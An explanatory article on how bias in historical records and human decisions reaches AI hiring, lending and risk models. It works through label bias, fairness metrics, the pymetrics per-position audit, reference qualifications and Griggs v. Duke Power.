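# Detecting systemic bias in historical data and human decisions used by AI systems

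## How past decisions reach an AI system

Employers, hospitals, lenders and courts use software to help decide which applicants to interview, which patients to treat first, which borrowers to trust and which defendants to release before trial. Much of this software uses machine learning, which means that a program, not a person, works out the rules for identifying a good applicant or a safe borrower. It derives them from records of earlier cases and then applies them to new ones.

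Records of past decisions reflect the habits of the people and institutions that made them. If a bank's officers spent thirty years turning down creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood, a program trained on the bank's files will tend to score applicants from that neighbourhood lower. Researchers call bias systemic when the ordinary workings of institutions put a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intends it. To detect it at its source, an investigator has to examine the records and the decisions behind them as well as the program's output.

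### One hiring system, from start to finish

As an example, a hypothetical company runs warehouses, hires shift supervisors, and has kept ten years of applications on file. Well before anyone applies, some people get training and a first promotion from earlier employers, and others do not. Some hear about the vacancy from a friend on the staff. A recruiter reads each applicant's CV and enters "invite" or "reject". Managers interview the invited applicants, hire some of them, and a year later rate each new supervisor from one to five.

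The company now asks a developer to build a screening model from these files. The developer has to choose a label, the recorded outcome or decision that the model will learn to predict. It could be the recruiter's entry, which exists for every applicant, or the manager's rating, which is closer to what the company cares about but exists only for people it hired. Both are opinions. The developer also chooses the inputs, such as years of supervisory experience, previous employers, gaps between jobs, postcode, and perhaps the whole text of the CV. Training then adjusts the model until its predictions match the label in the old files as closely as possible, with no other standard of what a good applicant is.

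The finished model gives each new applicant a score, and a cut-off turns the score into "recommend" or "do not recommend". A recruiter acts on the recommendation or never opens the applicant's file. The result goes into the records and may become training data for the next model.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines decisions at many employers that bought their screening from one vendor, pymetrics. A pymetrics model scores each application, the score becomes a yes-or-no recommendation, and the employer uses that recommendation in deciding whom to interview, reject and hire. The paper analyses 1,746 positions separately because US guidelines define employment discrimination job by job. Its findings support the view that hiring algorithms can put some groups at a disadvantage.

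### Where the bias gets in

The most obvious way for a prejudiced decision to reach an AI system is as a label in its training data. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applicants, using admission files from earlier years. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the selectors of those years had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background. A medical journal wrote at the time that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The same would happen at the warehouse company if its recruiters had marked women down and its developer used the recruiters' column as the label.

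Choosing the managers' ratings may not help. A rating is a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters, which here is how well someone does the job. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of using prescribed pain medication as a proxy for a patient's pain. If the error in a proxy is purely random, a model with enough data will learn much the same parameters as it would from the correct measure. Error that differs by group is more harmful. If managers watch one group of factory workers more closely, they will record more of that group's mistakes, whatever the true rates. This kind of systematic gap between a label and what it stands for is called label bias. A prejudiced admission decision is another example.

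The ratings column is also blank for everyone the company turned away. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that a lender has the same problem, since it only learns whether the people it lent to repay.

Past decisions also affect an AI system's inputs. A woman whose last employer repeatedly passed women over for promotion has fewer years as a supervisor on her CV. The risk-scoring tool COMPAS used defendants' prior arrests and the arrests of their friends and family. Suresh and Guttag count these among the inputs that mismeasure some groups more than others, because police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily.

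Data can also under-represent a group, meaning that they contain too few examples of it for the model to predict well for its members. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection for training image-recognition systems, came from the United States and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on several kinds of picture from India and Pakistan. Even in a representative sample, a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of the data, and the model may still be less reliable for that group.

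The right repair depends on the route by which bias reached the system. Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses smiles on women more often than on men, so she collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. The other has a model that rarely rates women as suitable for a job. He also collects many more records of women, but nothing changes, because his labels are human ratings of candidates and the new ratings contain the same bias.

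### Why deleting the group column is not enough

Deleting the column for sex or race before training, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, is a limited remedy because other inputs encode the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a first name, which may reveal gender by itself, and a person's browsing history, which may do so in combination. *Beyond the Name* (2026) notes that public-sector employers do something similar by hand, routinely blacking out names, gender and nationality on applications.

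In a hypothetical example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, all equally qualified, and prejudiced recruiters invite 40% of the men and 20% of the women. Sixty of the women and 10 of the men have a gap in their employment, which the recruiters ignore. They invite 12 women and 4 men from the 70 people with a gap, or 23%, and 8 women and 36 men from the 130 without one, or 34%. A model trained on these decisions with data on gaps but not gender will therefore give people with a gap lower scores. Its average score is about 27% for women and 33% for men, so the recruiters' 20-point difference shrinks to between 5 and 6 points. The ten men with gaps also receive the lower score.

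Add more inputs of this sort and the difference climbs back towards 20. Mitchell and colleagues put the limiting case in symbols. Write A for the group, X for all the other inputs and Y for the label. If the other inputs together predict the group almost perfectly, then

E(Y | A, X) = E(Y | X),

meaning that the best prediction with the group column and the best prediction without it are the same.

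Experiments suggest that job applications can reveal ethnicity and gender even without names or explicit gender terms. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 neutral CVs for the Singapore job market and made 4,000 variants with no names but with small social markers for four ethnicities and two genders. The languages an applicant listed were enough for a language model to infer ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped it infer gender. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested nine models that turn text into numbers, using biographies. Removing explicit gender terms from the biographies made gender much harder to recover, though not impossible.

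Both of those studies used constructed CVs, and a model that can infer someone's gender does not necessarily use it. *PopResume* (2026) provides more direct evidence of such use. In 49 of its 80 test cases without protected attributes in the CV, the screening model inferred the attribute from other details and used it in the score.

*Study of the influence of a biased database* (2025), however, found in a simulation of interview selection that deleting the discriminating information weakened the effect of biased training data, provided the remaining variables were not too correlated with that information. This fits the arithmetic above, but the condition is hard to meet with a full CV. A company that discards the column altogether also can no longer check how men and women fare.

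### Accurate records of an unjust past

Sometimes the record is wrong, and sometimes it is right about a world that was unfair. Suresh and Guttag reserve the term historical bias for the latter, which exists even when the data are perfectly measured and sampled. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched the facts, and people could still object to it. (Google changed its results to show more women.)

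Mitchell and colleagues make much the same distinction between societal bias, which is a moral concern, and statistical bias, which covers unrepresentative samples and measurement error. Arrest data contain measurement error because arrests are a poor measure of crime, especially for groups that the police watch closely. Perfect measurement of crime would remove the statistical bias, but the data would still contain societal bias because crime rates themselves reflect social conditions, including how the law defines a crime.

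A single column can have both measurement error and historical bias. If the warehouse company's software drops part-time work when it adds up years of experience, a correct count will fix the error. If the count is right but earlier employers promoted men first, recounting won't help, and the investigator has to find out how the applicants came to have those years. A larger sample fixes neither problem. Suresh and Guttag capture this by separating the step that selects people for the dataset from the steps that turn their true characteristics and outcomes into recorded ones. They place both measurement error and historical bias in the recording steps. This is clearly right for measurement error, but it fits poorly with their own definition of historical bias, which can exist even when the recording is perfect.

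*A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) holds that discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, which it defines as inaccuracy or inefficiency in the model or data. But a crime record can be perfectly accurate and still carry discriminatory bias. An auditor who took the paper's claim literally would stop looking for bias once the data proved accurate.

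### The NIST categories

The best-known official classification comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Its Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), sorts bias into three categories: systemic, human, and statistical and computational.

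Systemic bias arises from the procedures and practices of institutions. It requires no conscious prejudice, only that most people follow the existing rules. At the warehouse company, filling vacancies through friends of current staff would be an example. Human bias covers systematic errors in people's thinking, often from mental shortcuts, such as when a recruiter forms a view from the first line of a CV and reads the rest to confirm it. Schwartz and colleagues warn that making people aware of such habits does not bring them under control. Statistical and computational bias covers unrepresentative samples, wrong data and models that are too simple or too closely fitted to their training data. NIST used an iceberg to illustrate the scheme, with technical biases above the water and human and systemic biases below.

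The categories overlap in practice. NIST classes measurement bias as statistical, but the reason arrests mismeasure crime may be a policing policy, which is systemic. NIST also uses "historical bias" as another name for systemic bias, a broader sense than the one in the previous section. The categories are more useful for deciding where to look for bias than for classifying each fault.

NIST made small corrections to SP 1270 (Schwartz and colleagues) nine days after releasing it in March 2022. In May 2026 the agency's catalogue entry for the report carried no notice of revision, replacement or withdrawal, and its page on harmful bias, NIST's *AI Research* (2020), still described the report as a first step and listed no successor. A companion document, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is under revision after the White House told the agency in a July 2025 plan to remove the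 framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects. That instruction does not mention SP 1270.

### The usual tests of a model

Most checks for bias start with the finished model. A model-level fairness test compares the model's outputs or errors across groups and takes the data as given. In what follows, D = 1 means the model recommends someone, S is the score, and, as before, Y is the label and A is the group.

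The selection-rate ratio compares how often the model recommends each group:

P(D = 1 | A = women) / P(D = 1 | A = men).

Computer scientists call a ratio of 1 between groups' selection rates demographic parity. US employment guidelines that Schwartz and colleagues quoted in 2022 generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

The false positive rate gap looks only at people whose label is negative, and asks how often the model recommends them anyway:

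P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = men) − P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = women).

Calibration within groups requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone. Of the people with a score of 0.7, 70% should have a positive label, in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and group a.

Suppose the developer tests the warehouse model on old applications from 300 men and 200 women, using the recruiters' decisions as the labels. For simplicity, the model gives only two scores, 0.7 and 0.2, and recommends everyone who scores 0.7.

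| | Men | Women | Needs the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends, recruiter invited | 84 | 35 | |
| Model recommends, recruiter rejected | 36 | 15 | |
| Model does not recommend, recruiter invited | 36 | 30 | |
| Model does not recommend, recruiter rejected | 144 | 120 | |
| Selection rate | 120/300 = 40% | 50/200 = 25% | No |
| False positive rate | 36/180 = 20% | 15/135 = 11% | Yes |
| Calibration: share invited at score 0.7 | 84/120 = 70% | 35/50 = 70% | Yes |
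| Calibration: share invited at score 0.2 | 36/180 = 20% | 30/150 = 20% | Yes |

The model is perfectly calibrated, but its selection-rate ratio is 0.625, well under four-fifths, and its false positive rate gap is 9 percentage points. A false positive helps a job candidate, though it would harm a defendant facing detention. The gap therefore favours men here, because the model selects a larger share of the men whom recruiters rejected than of the women they rejected.

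Such disagreements between tests have a mathematical cause. Mitchell and colleagues review proofs that calibration and equal error rates can hold together only if the groups have the same share of positive labels or the model predicts perfectly. This conflict was central to the public dispute over COMPAS, in which both sides made correct claims. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool had wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants, among those whom the police did not rearrest. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that among defendants with high scores, the share whom the police rearrested was about the same for each race.

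Both sides also used rearrest as the label, just as two of the three tests on the warehouse model treat the recruiters' old decisions as correct. A biased label distorts any test that uses it. Mitchell and colleagues give this as one reason to compare selection rates alone when measurement error differs by group. The selection-rate ratio does not use the label, but it also does not account for whether the men and women who applied were equally qualified.

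## What tests of the model alone miss

A test counts a model's output as an error when it differs from the label. If a prejudiced recruiter turned down a good applicant and the model recommends that applicant, the test records a false positive, although the recommendation was right. If the recruiter invited a weak applicant from a favoured group and the model recommends that applicant too, the test counts the recommendation as correct. Correcting such labels changes both the number of false positives in a group and the number of negatives, which are the two numbers used to calculate the group's false positive rate.

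*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example with younger and older job applicants. Employers rejected 100 people in each group. The model recommends 30 of the rejected younger applicants and 20 of the rejected older ones, so the false positive rate gap is 0.10 in favour of younger applicants.

Now suppose that another 20 younger applicants got a callback (an invitation to interview) only because of their age, and that the model recommended 15 of them. With correct labels these 20 count as negatives, which makes 45 false positives out of 120. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 rejected older applicants deserved a callback, and that the model recommended 15 of those. They stop being false positives, which leaves 5 out of 80. The gap is now

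45/120 − 5/80 = 0.375 − 0.0625 = 0.3125.

It has tripled, although the model's recommendations are exactly the same as before.

The tripling depends on the two 15s. If the model recommended a of the relabelled younger applicants and b of the relabelled older ones, the corrected gap is (30 + a)/120 − (20 − b)/80. Other values of a and b can give very different gaps.

| Relabelled younger applicants the model recommended (a) | Relabelled older applicants the model recommended (b) | Corrected gap |
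|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 0.3125 |
| 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.125 |
| 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 |

A model that closely imitates prejudiced employers would probably recommend many of the young people they favoured and few of the older people they wrongly rejected. This is closer to the second row than the first. The error in the measured gap depends on which people have the wrong label, so an auditor who knows only that the labels are biased against older people cannot tell how large the error is, or whether the measured gap is too small or too large.

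### An experiment with real employers' decisions

Ordinary hiring files do not show which labels are wrong. Sariola and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using data from a correspondence study, an experiment in which researchers send employers applications that are alike except for signs of group membership. The data came from a study published in 2019 by the economists Neumark, Burn and Button, who sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The jobs were in retail sales, office administration, cleaning and security, and the invented applicants were aged 29 to 31, 49 to 51 or 64 to 66. Compared with the youngest group, employers called back the middle group 18% less often and the oldest group 35% less often. Because the résumés were comparable, the callback rates should have been about equal if age made no difference.

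Sariola and colleagues merged the two older groups. The callback rate was then 19% for younger applicants and 14% for older ones. They trained two models to predict callbacks, as a firm might to automate its screening. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and the other was a small neural network. The inputs included age group as well as city, gender, typing speed, Spanish and volunteer work, so a firm that deleted the age column might see a smaller effect. In every test the model recommended the 16% of applicants with the highest scores, to match the employers' overall callback rate.

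The experiment compares three treatments of the data. The first leaves everything as it was. The second, a common remedy, equalises callback rates in the training data by deleting older applicants without a callback, at random, until both groups have the same rate. The third repairs the labels, as follows:

1. Train a random forest to predict callbacks from the résumé and the age group.
2. For each applicant, compute two predictions, one with the age group set to "younger" and one with it set to "older", leaving the rest of the résumé alone. The difference, τ(x) = Ŷ(x, younger) − Ŷ(x, older), estimates how much youth raises the chance of a callback for someone with résumé x.
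3. Among younger applicants with a callback, find the one with the largest τ and change the label to "no callback".
4. Among older applicants without a callback, find one whose age probably cost them the callback, and change the label to "callback".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the two callback rates are equal.

By the paper's reasoning, step 4 should pick the older applicant with the largest τ, the one whom age hurt most, but the printed algorithm picks the one with the smallest. If the code did the same, the repair gave callbacks to the older applicants for whom age had mattered least.

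Based on the paper's callback counts, the repair would change about 408 labels in each group across the whole dataset, or 2% of all labels.

### A gap that changes direction

These are the results for the random forest. A positive gap means that the model favours younger applicants.

| Training data | Labels used in the test | False positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Original | 0.038 |
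| Equalised callback rates | Original | −0.031 |
| Equalised callback rates | Repaired | 0.042 |
| Repaired labels | Repaired | 0.017 |

An auditor with only the original labels would conclude from the second row that equalising had slightly overcorrected and the model now favoured older people. On the repaired labels, the same method of training favours younger people by about 4 percentage points, a large gap for a model that recommends only 16% of applicants. The neural network had a larger gap on repaired labels, 0.095, after training on equalised callback rates. The "≈ 10%" disparity in the paper's abstract comes from this result.

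Equalising callback rates fails because the random deletions change how many older applicants have a negative label but don't correct the biased labels that remain. The training data still contain younger people who got a callback because of their age and older people who missed one because of theirs, and the model learns from both. Training on repaired labels cut the random forest's gap by 60%, from 0.042 to 0.017, and lowered the paper's measure of accuracy by about one percentage point.

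More discrimination in the labels made the test more misleading. Sariola and colleagues removed older applicants with callbacks until the difference in callback rates had roughly doubled, to 10 points. The random forest trained on equalised rates then had a gap of −0.038 on the original labels and 0.133 on the repaired ones.

In real applicant pools, unlike the experiment's, age groups also usually differ in more than age. To imitate this, the researchers resampled the data so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones listed Spanish, which employers liked. They again trained on equalised callback rates. The random forest's gap was about −0.08 on original labels and 0.145 on repaired labels, and the neural network's was −0.11 and 0.27. With a split this uneven, even the model trained on repaired labels began to favour younger applicants.

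### How far to trust the repaired labels

All of these reversals depend on the repaired labels being closer to the truth than the originals. The number of labels to change has a fairly solid basis, since the résumés were comparable by design and equal callback rates are the natural target. But there is more than one way to equalize the rates. The algorithm removes callbacks from younger applicants and gives the same number to older ones. Someone who thought the younger applicants' treatment was the proper standard would leave their labels unchanged and give callbacks to nearly 1,200 more older applicants.

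Choosing whose labels to change is much less reliable, because it depends on an estimate of how age affected each kind of applicant. The forest that supplies this estimate predicts callbacks poorly. Given one applicant who got a callback and one who did not, the random forest trained on untouched data scored the one with the callback higher about 58% of the time and the neural network 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. The table of a and b shows that the corrected gap is very sensitive to which individuals are relabelled.

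The 0.017 figure has another weakness. The researchers repaired the training and test labels by the same method, so if a model learned the method's mistakes, the test would count those mistakes as correct. A fair test would need labels from another source. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of true applicant quality, and these data cannot provide one because the applicants are not real.

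The published counts also allow a check on the size of the reversal. If the model's recommendations stay the same, relabelling 408 people in each group can move the gap by at most

408/(10,896 + 408) + 408/(21,945 − 408) ≈ 0.055,

where 10,896 and 21,945 are the numbers of younger and older applicants without a callback. That is enough to turn −0.031 into a positive number, but the reported move is 0.073, so something besides the labels probably differed between the two runs. The paper describes one such pair as "two identically trained models", which suggests that each had its own training run, and chance differences between runs may explain part of it. The neural network's swing of 0.38 in the Spanish experiment is harder still to put down to labels, since relabelling cannot move the gap by much more than the difference in callback rates that it removes.

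The experiment is good evidence that label bias can reverse the result of a fairness test, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is. The arithmetic in the worked example is enough to support the basic argument. A simpler test works for this kind of data without repairing it. Because the younger and older résumés are comparable, an auditor can run them through the model and compare how often it recommends each group. Any sizeable difference would be hard to explain by qualifications.

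### Selection rates without a yardstick

With real applicants, that simple comparison loses most of its force. It still avoids the label, but the groups may differ in their qualifications.

The warehouse company's model recommended 40% of men and 25% of women, a ratio of 0.625. The ratio alone does not show whether the model was fair. If the women were as well qualified as the men, the model treated them unfairly. If fewer of them had ever supervised anyone, the model may have applied the same standard to both, and the investigator should ask why fewer women had the experience, since earlier employers may have refused to promote them. Equal rates would not show that the model was fair either. If the women were better qualified on average, a model that recommended 40% of each group would be holding women to a higher standard.

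US law treats the ratio as a starting point. The federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), also allow a smaller difference to count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) explains that employers are liable for an adverse impact only if it is unjustified or avoidable, and that they can justify a screening test by showing that it is valid, meaning that it predicts job performance. To show this, an employer needs some record of job performance, such as managers' ratings. The auditor did not need this label to calculate the ratio, but any bias in it can affect whether the test is judged valid.

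### A vendor whose tools passed

The largest study of hiring algorithms in use relies on selection rates, and its results depend heavily on how the auditor groups the data. Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 4 million applications made between December 2018 and December 2022 and screened by the vendor pymetrics for 156 employers.

Applicants to pymetrics' clients play online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a model using at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative examples. The label is therefore close to "resembles the people who already work here", and it carries over whatever shaped the employer's earlier hiring. The company says it removes bias from each model before use. Outside researchers it funded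 inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had trained them under a constraint against adverse impact.

Taken together, the recommendations pass the four-fifths rule. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants, so the lowest ratio is 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis with the same conclusion.

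Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% met both conditions, as did 5.3% of the 883 with enough data on Asian applicants. These figures are corrected for the false positives that hundreds of tests will produce. Without the correction, they would be 17.6% and 8.5%. The corrected figure for white applicants was 0.5%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the higher figures for Black and Asian applicants.

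The affected positions were popular ones. They received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these groups at the same rate as the most-favoured group for each position, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants. In the paper they are shares of applications, and the share of Black applicants who applied to at least one affected position is 31%.)

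Pooling hides such differences because they can cancel out. Suppose a tool recommends 240 of 300 Black applicants and 210 of 300 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 60 of 200 Black applicants and 100 of 200 white applicants for finance jobs. The pooled rates are 60% for Black applicants and 62% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.97, but the ratio for finance jobs is 0.60. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official example for New York City's law on hiring audits appears to merge data in this way.

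This fault lies in how auditors use a model-level test, and testing at the right level fixes it. The per-position figures still don't show whether the gaps are warranted, because Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models picked good workers. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, which the researchers expect led them to undercount adverse impact. The findings also come from one vendor with an unusual, game-based product. According to Stanford University's (2026) announcement of the study, the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased. Possible causes include the choice of current employees as positive examples and the games themselves, but selection rates cannot distinguish between them.

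### Rejection from every job

Testing one position at a time also misses how often people who apply for several positions are rejected from all of them. The average rejection rate in these data is about 42%. If four employers each rejected applicants independently at that rate, only about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected by all four. Among applicants to four positions screened by pymetrics, 10% were rejected from all four. Among applicants to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, while independent decisions at the same rate would reject almost nobody ten times. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection and suggest that employers' reliance on one vendor causes it. An applicant's game results stay on file for 330 days, so one poor session can hurt their applications to several firms.

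Some repeated rejection would happen without any shared vendor, because weak applicants tend to get rejected in many places. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier correspondence study of 108 large US firms, where rejections from every job were about as common as they would be if the firms decided independently. That comparison is of limited help because the study's researchers wrote the résumés to be equally appealing, so there were few weak applicants for all the firms to reject. The pymetrics figures show that the same people fail repeatedly, but not how much of this is due to the shared software.

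### What model-level tests remain good for

A selection-rate test is easy to run and can show a gap that affects people now, even if no one knows how the gap arose. In US law, adverse impact can be enough to open an investigation, though it does not prove that the employer broke the law. A company that waited for a complete history of its records before checking its model's output could turn away thousands of people in the meantime.

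Error rates are also informative when the labels are trustworthy. The smile detector in the previous section has trustworthy labels because people can look at a photograph again and agree on whether the woman in it is smiling. If the detector misses smiles more often in women than in men, the fault lies in the model or its sample of pictures, and comparing error rates will reveal it.

Tests with constructed inputs reveal more, since the investigator controls the qualifications. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated résumé screening with language models and found significant gender and racial discrimination in some systems, especially against Black men. Such a test can show that a model treats similar people differently, but not where the model learned to do so or whether the employer's own recruiters do the same.

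An error-rate test on doubtful labels still has some use if the auditor works out how many labels would have to be wrong to change the result. In the warehouse company's test data, the model recommended 36 of the 180 men whom recruiters had rejected and 15 of the 135 women, a gap of 9 percentage points. Suppose the men's labels are right. If recruiters should have invited the 15 rejected women whom the model recommended, the true gap is 20 points. For the true gap to be zero, 60 of the 120 women whom both the recruiters and the model rejected would have to be mislabelled instead. The company can have someone reread a sample of those women's applications.

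## Tracing the records and choosing whom to compare

Before testing anything, an investigator should find out where each column of the dataset came from. A column headed "income" looks like a fact about the applicant, but it is a figure that someone typed into a form under instructions that may have changed several times. Four questions bring out most of the problems:

1. Who recorded this, and from what source?
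2. What rule did they follow, and what did they stand to gain or lose by what they wrote?
3. For whom is it missing?
4. When did the rule change?

In this invented example, a bank wants to train a model on its personal loan applications from 2012 to 2023. The investigator reads old manuals, talks to loan officers and fills in a table.

| Column | Who recorded it | Rule and incentive | Missing for | Changes |
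|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Loan officer, from payslips | Full-time wages only | Self-employed people | Part-time pay counts from 2017 |
| Postcode | Applicant | Officers refused most people from listed "risk areas" | Almost nobody | Bank dropped the list in 2015 |
| Late payments | Credit bureau | Lenders report them, but landlords don't report rent paid on time | People who have never borrowed, including many recent immigrants | Bureau added phone bills in 2019 |
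| Risk grade | Loan officer | Personal judgement; officers lose their bonus if loans go bad | People an officer discouraged from applying | Scorecard from 2018 |
| Repaid | Branch manager | Manager may allow extra time before recording a default | Everyone refused a loan | Head office decides from 2020 |

Most rows give the investigator something to check. If women's median recorded income jumps from 19,000 to 23,000 between 2016 and 2017 while men's barely moves, the new form is the likely cause. A model trained on all the years would then treat the women in the older files as poorer than they were. The "repaid" column, which the bank would probably choose as its label, has a worse problem. If managers gave extra time mainly to customers they knew socially, two people who paid equally late could have different labels, so the investigator would need to test that column separately.

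People whom officers discouraged from applying have no row in the file. No calculation on the data will reveal them, so the investigator has to ask the officers or look for other evidence, such as a branch with unusually few applications from one part of town.

### Who counts as equally qualified

Once investigators know where each column in the data came from, they must decide whom to compare with whom. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical clinic. A nurse takes each patient's medical history and writes it up, with some freedom over the wording. A doctor reads the notes, talks to the patient and decides whether to recommend screening for bowel cancer. Three economists then look for racial discrimination in the doctor's recommendations.

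One economist sends the doctor Black and white patients with identical notes, and finds that the doctor recommends screening slightly less often for the white patients. A second has the patients tell the nurse identical histories, and finds that white patients get slightly more recommendations because the nurse describes their histories in more serious language. A third compares patients with the same cancer status, and finds that white patients get many more recommendations. Black patients have had less contact with doctors in the past, so they less often know whether their parents or grandparents had cancer.

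All three economists measured correctly. They disagree because each used a different reference qualification, the measure by which two people count as equally qualified when their treatment is compared. With Q for the reference qualification, and D and A for the decision and the group as before, the gap to measure is

P(D = 1 | Q = q, A = men) − P(D = 1 | Q = q, A = women).

If the reference qualification Q is everything the decision-maker sees, the gap reflects only different treatment by that decision-maker. The gap is the raw difference in selection rates if Q is set to the same value for everyone. The four-fifths rule compares raw selection rates, so it also uses a reference qualification, though people who apply it rarely say so.

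A made-up example shows how much can depend on Q. An employer hires every applicant with a school diploma and nobody else. There are 100 applicants from each of two groups, who started school equally able. In group 1, 80 people can do the job and 60 of those have a diploma. Group 2 had worse schools and less training, so 40 people can do the job and 20 of those have a diploma. Everyone with a diploma can do the job.

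| People compared | Hired, group 1 | Hired, group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal diplomas: those who have one | 60 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 0 points |
| Equal job performance: those able to do the job | 60 of 80 | 20 of 40 | 25 points |
| Equal early opportunity: everyone who started school | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40 points |

The comparison at equal diplomas shows that the employer applied its rule evenly. Comparing people who can do the job shows that the rule itself turns away half the capable people in group 2 and a quarter of those in group 1. The 40-point gap also includes the effect of poor schooling on people's ability to do the job, which the employer did not cause and might not be able to fix. Interpreting that gap also requires assuming that the groups started out equal, which an investigator can seldom check.

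Bohren and colleagues think a setting may have several reasonable choices of Q, and they ask researchers to state theirs. They note that using job performance as Q brings the measure close to the legal idea of disparate impact, or unjustified adverse impact. Job performance is usually the most useful choice for a company checking its own hiring data, if it has trustworthy performance records.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

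The best-known legal case about a race-blind rule concerns a power station in North Carolina. Duke Power had employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best jobs paid less than the worst jobs in the other four operating departments. In the mid-1950s it began requiring a high school diploma for the better departments, and when it stopped confining Black workers to the Labor Department, it also required a diploma to transfer out. In 1965 it added two aptitude tests, which existing employees without a diploma could take instead.

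In *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, government lawyers Griswold, Leonard and colleagues (1970) urged the Supreme Court to take the case. They cited census figures showing that 12.8% of non-white men over 25 had 12 years of schooling, compared with 34.6% of white men, a ratio of 0.37. The pass marks on the tests were the national medians for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed each test.

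The appeals court had nevertheless found the diploma rule lawful, partly because the company applied it fairly to both races. A statistical comparison of Black and white workers with equal education would also have made the rule look fair, since it let in workers of either race who had diplomas and kept out those who did not. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1971. According to the North Carolina African American Heritage Commission's *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Court held that the law forbids hiring criteria that exclude people by race in practice and do not measure the ability to do the job. The diploma probably did not measure that ability, since, as Griswold and colleagues pointed out, white employees without one had performed satisfactorily in the better departments and won promotion there.

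Those same white employees complicate the textbook version of the case. They held good jobs without diplomas, while Black workers without diplomas did not, so a comparison at equal education across the whole workforce would have shown a large racial gap. The rule would have seemed neutral only when considered apart from the plant's history. An investigator who asked when the rule began and to whom it applied would have found the difference quickly.

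### Adjusting for too much or too little

The usual statistical test for discrimination is a regression, which estimates the gap between groups after adjusting for other facts, or "controls". Adjusting for the diploma at Duke Power would have removed most of the gap the court objected to. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, credit this argument to legal scholar Ian Ayres, who called the error included-variable bias. Economists call a control "bad" when it is itself a product of discrimination.

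Redlining, the refusal of mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods, is a cruder case. A regression that adjusted for neighbourhood would show no racial discrimination, because lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate. The invented bank's "risk areas" raise the same problem for any test on its files from before 2015.

Leaving out a legitimate difference causes the opposite error, omitted-variable bias. Suppose officers approve 80% of applicants with a clean payment history and 30% of the rest, whatever their race. If 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants have a clean history, the approval rates are 65% and 55%. An investigator whose data lack payment history would find a 10-point gap and might wrongly accuse the officers of treating applicants with the same history differently by race.

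But payment history can also be a bad control. If earlier lenders charged Black borrowers higher interest, that discrimination caused some of the late payments. The investigator should adjust for late payments when asking whether this bank's officers treat the two races alike, but not when asking how much earlier lenders' conduct lowers the approval rate today. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) revised their framework to make this choice explicit. The researcher first lists the earlier decisions whose discrimination the study is meant to capture, and that list determines which controls are good.

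*Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) used real earnings data to estimate that Black people earned $2,230 a year less when their background characteristics were held fixed. The estimate rose to $3,740 when it also included the effect of discrimination on those characteristics. An analyst who reported only the smaller figure would have left out 40% of the larger one.

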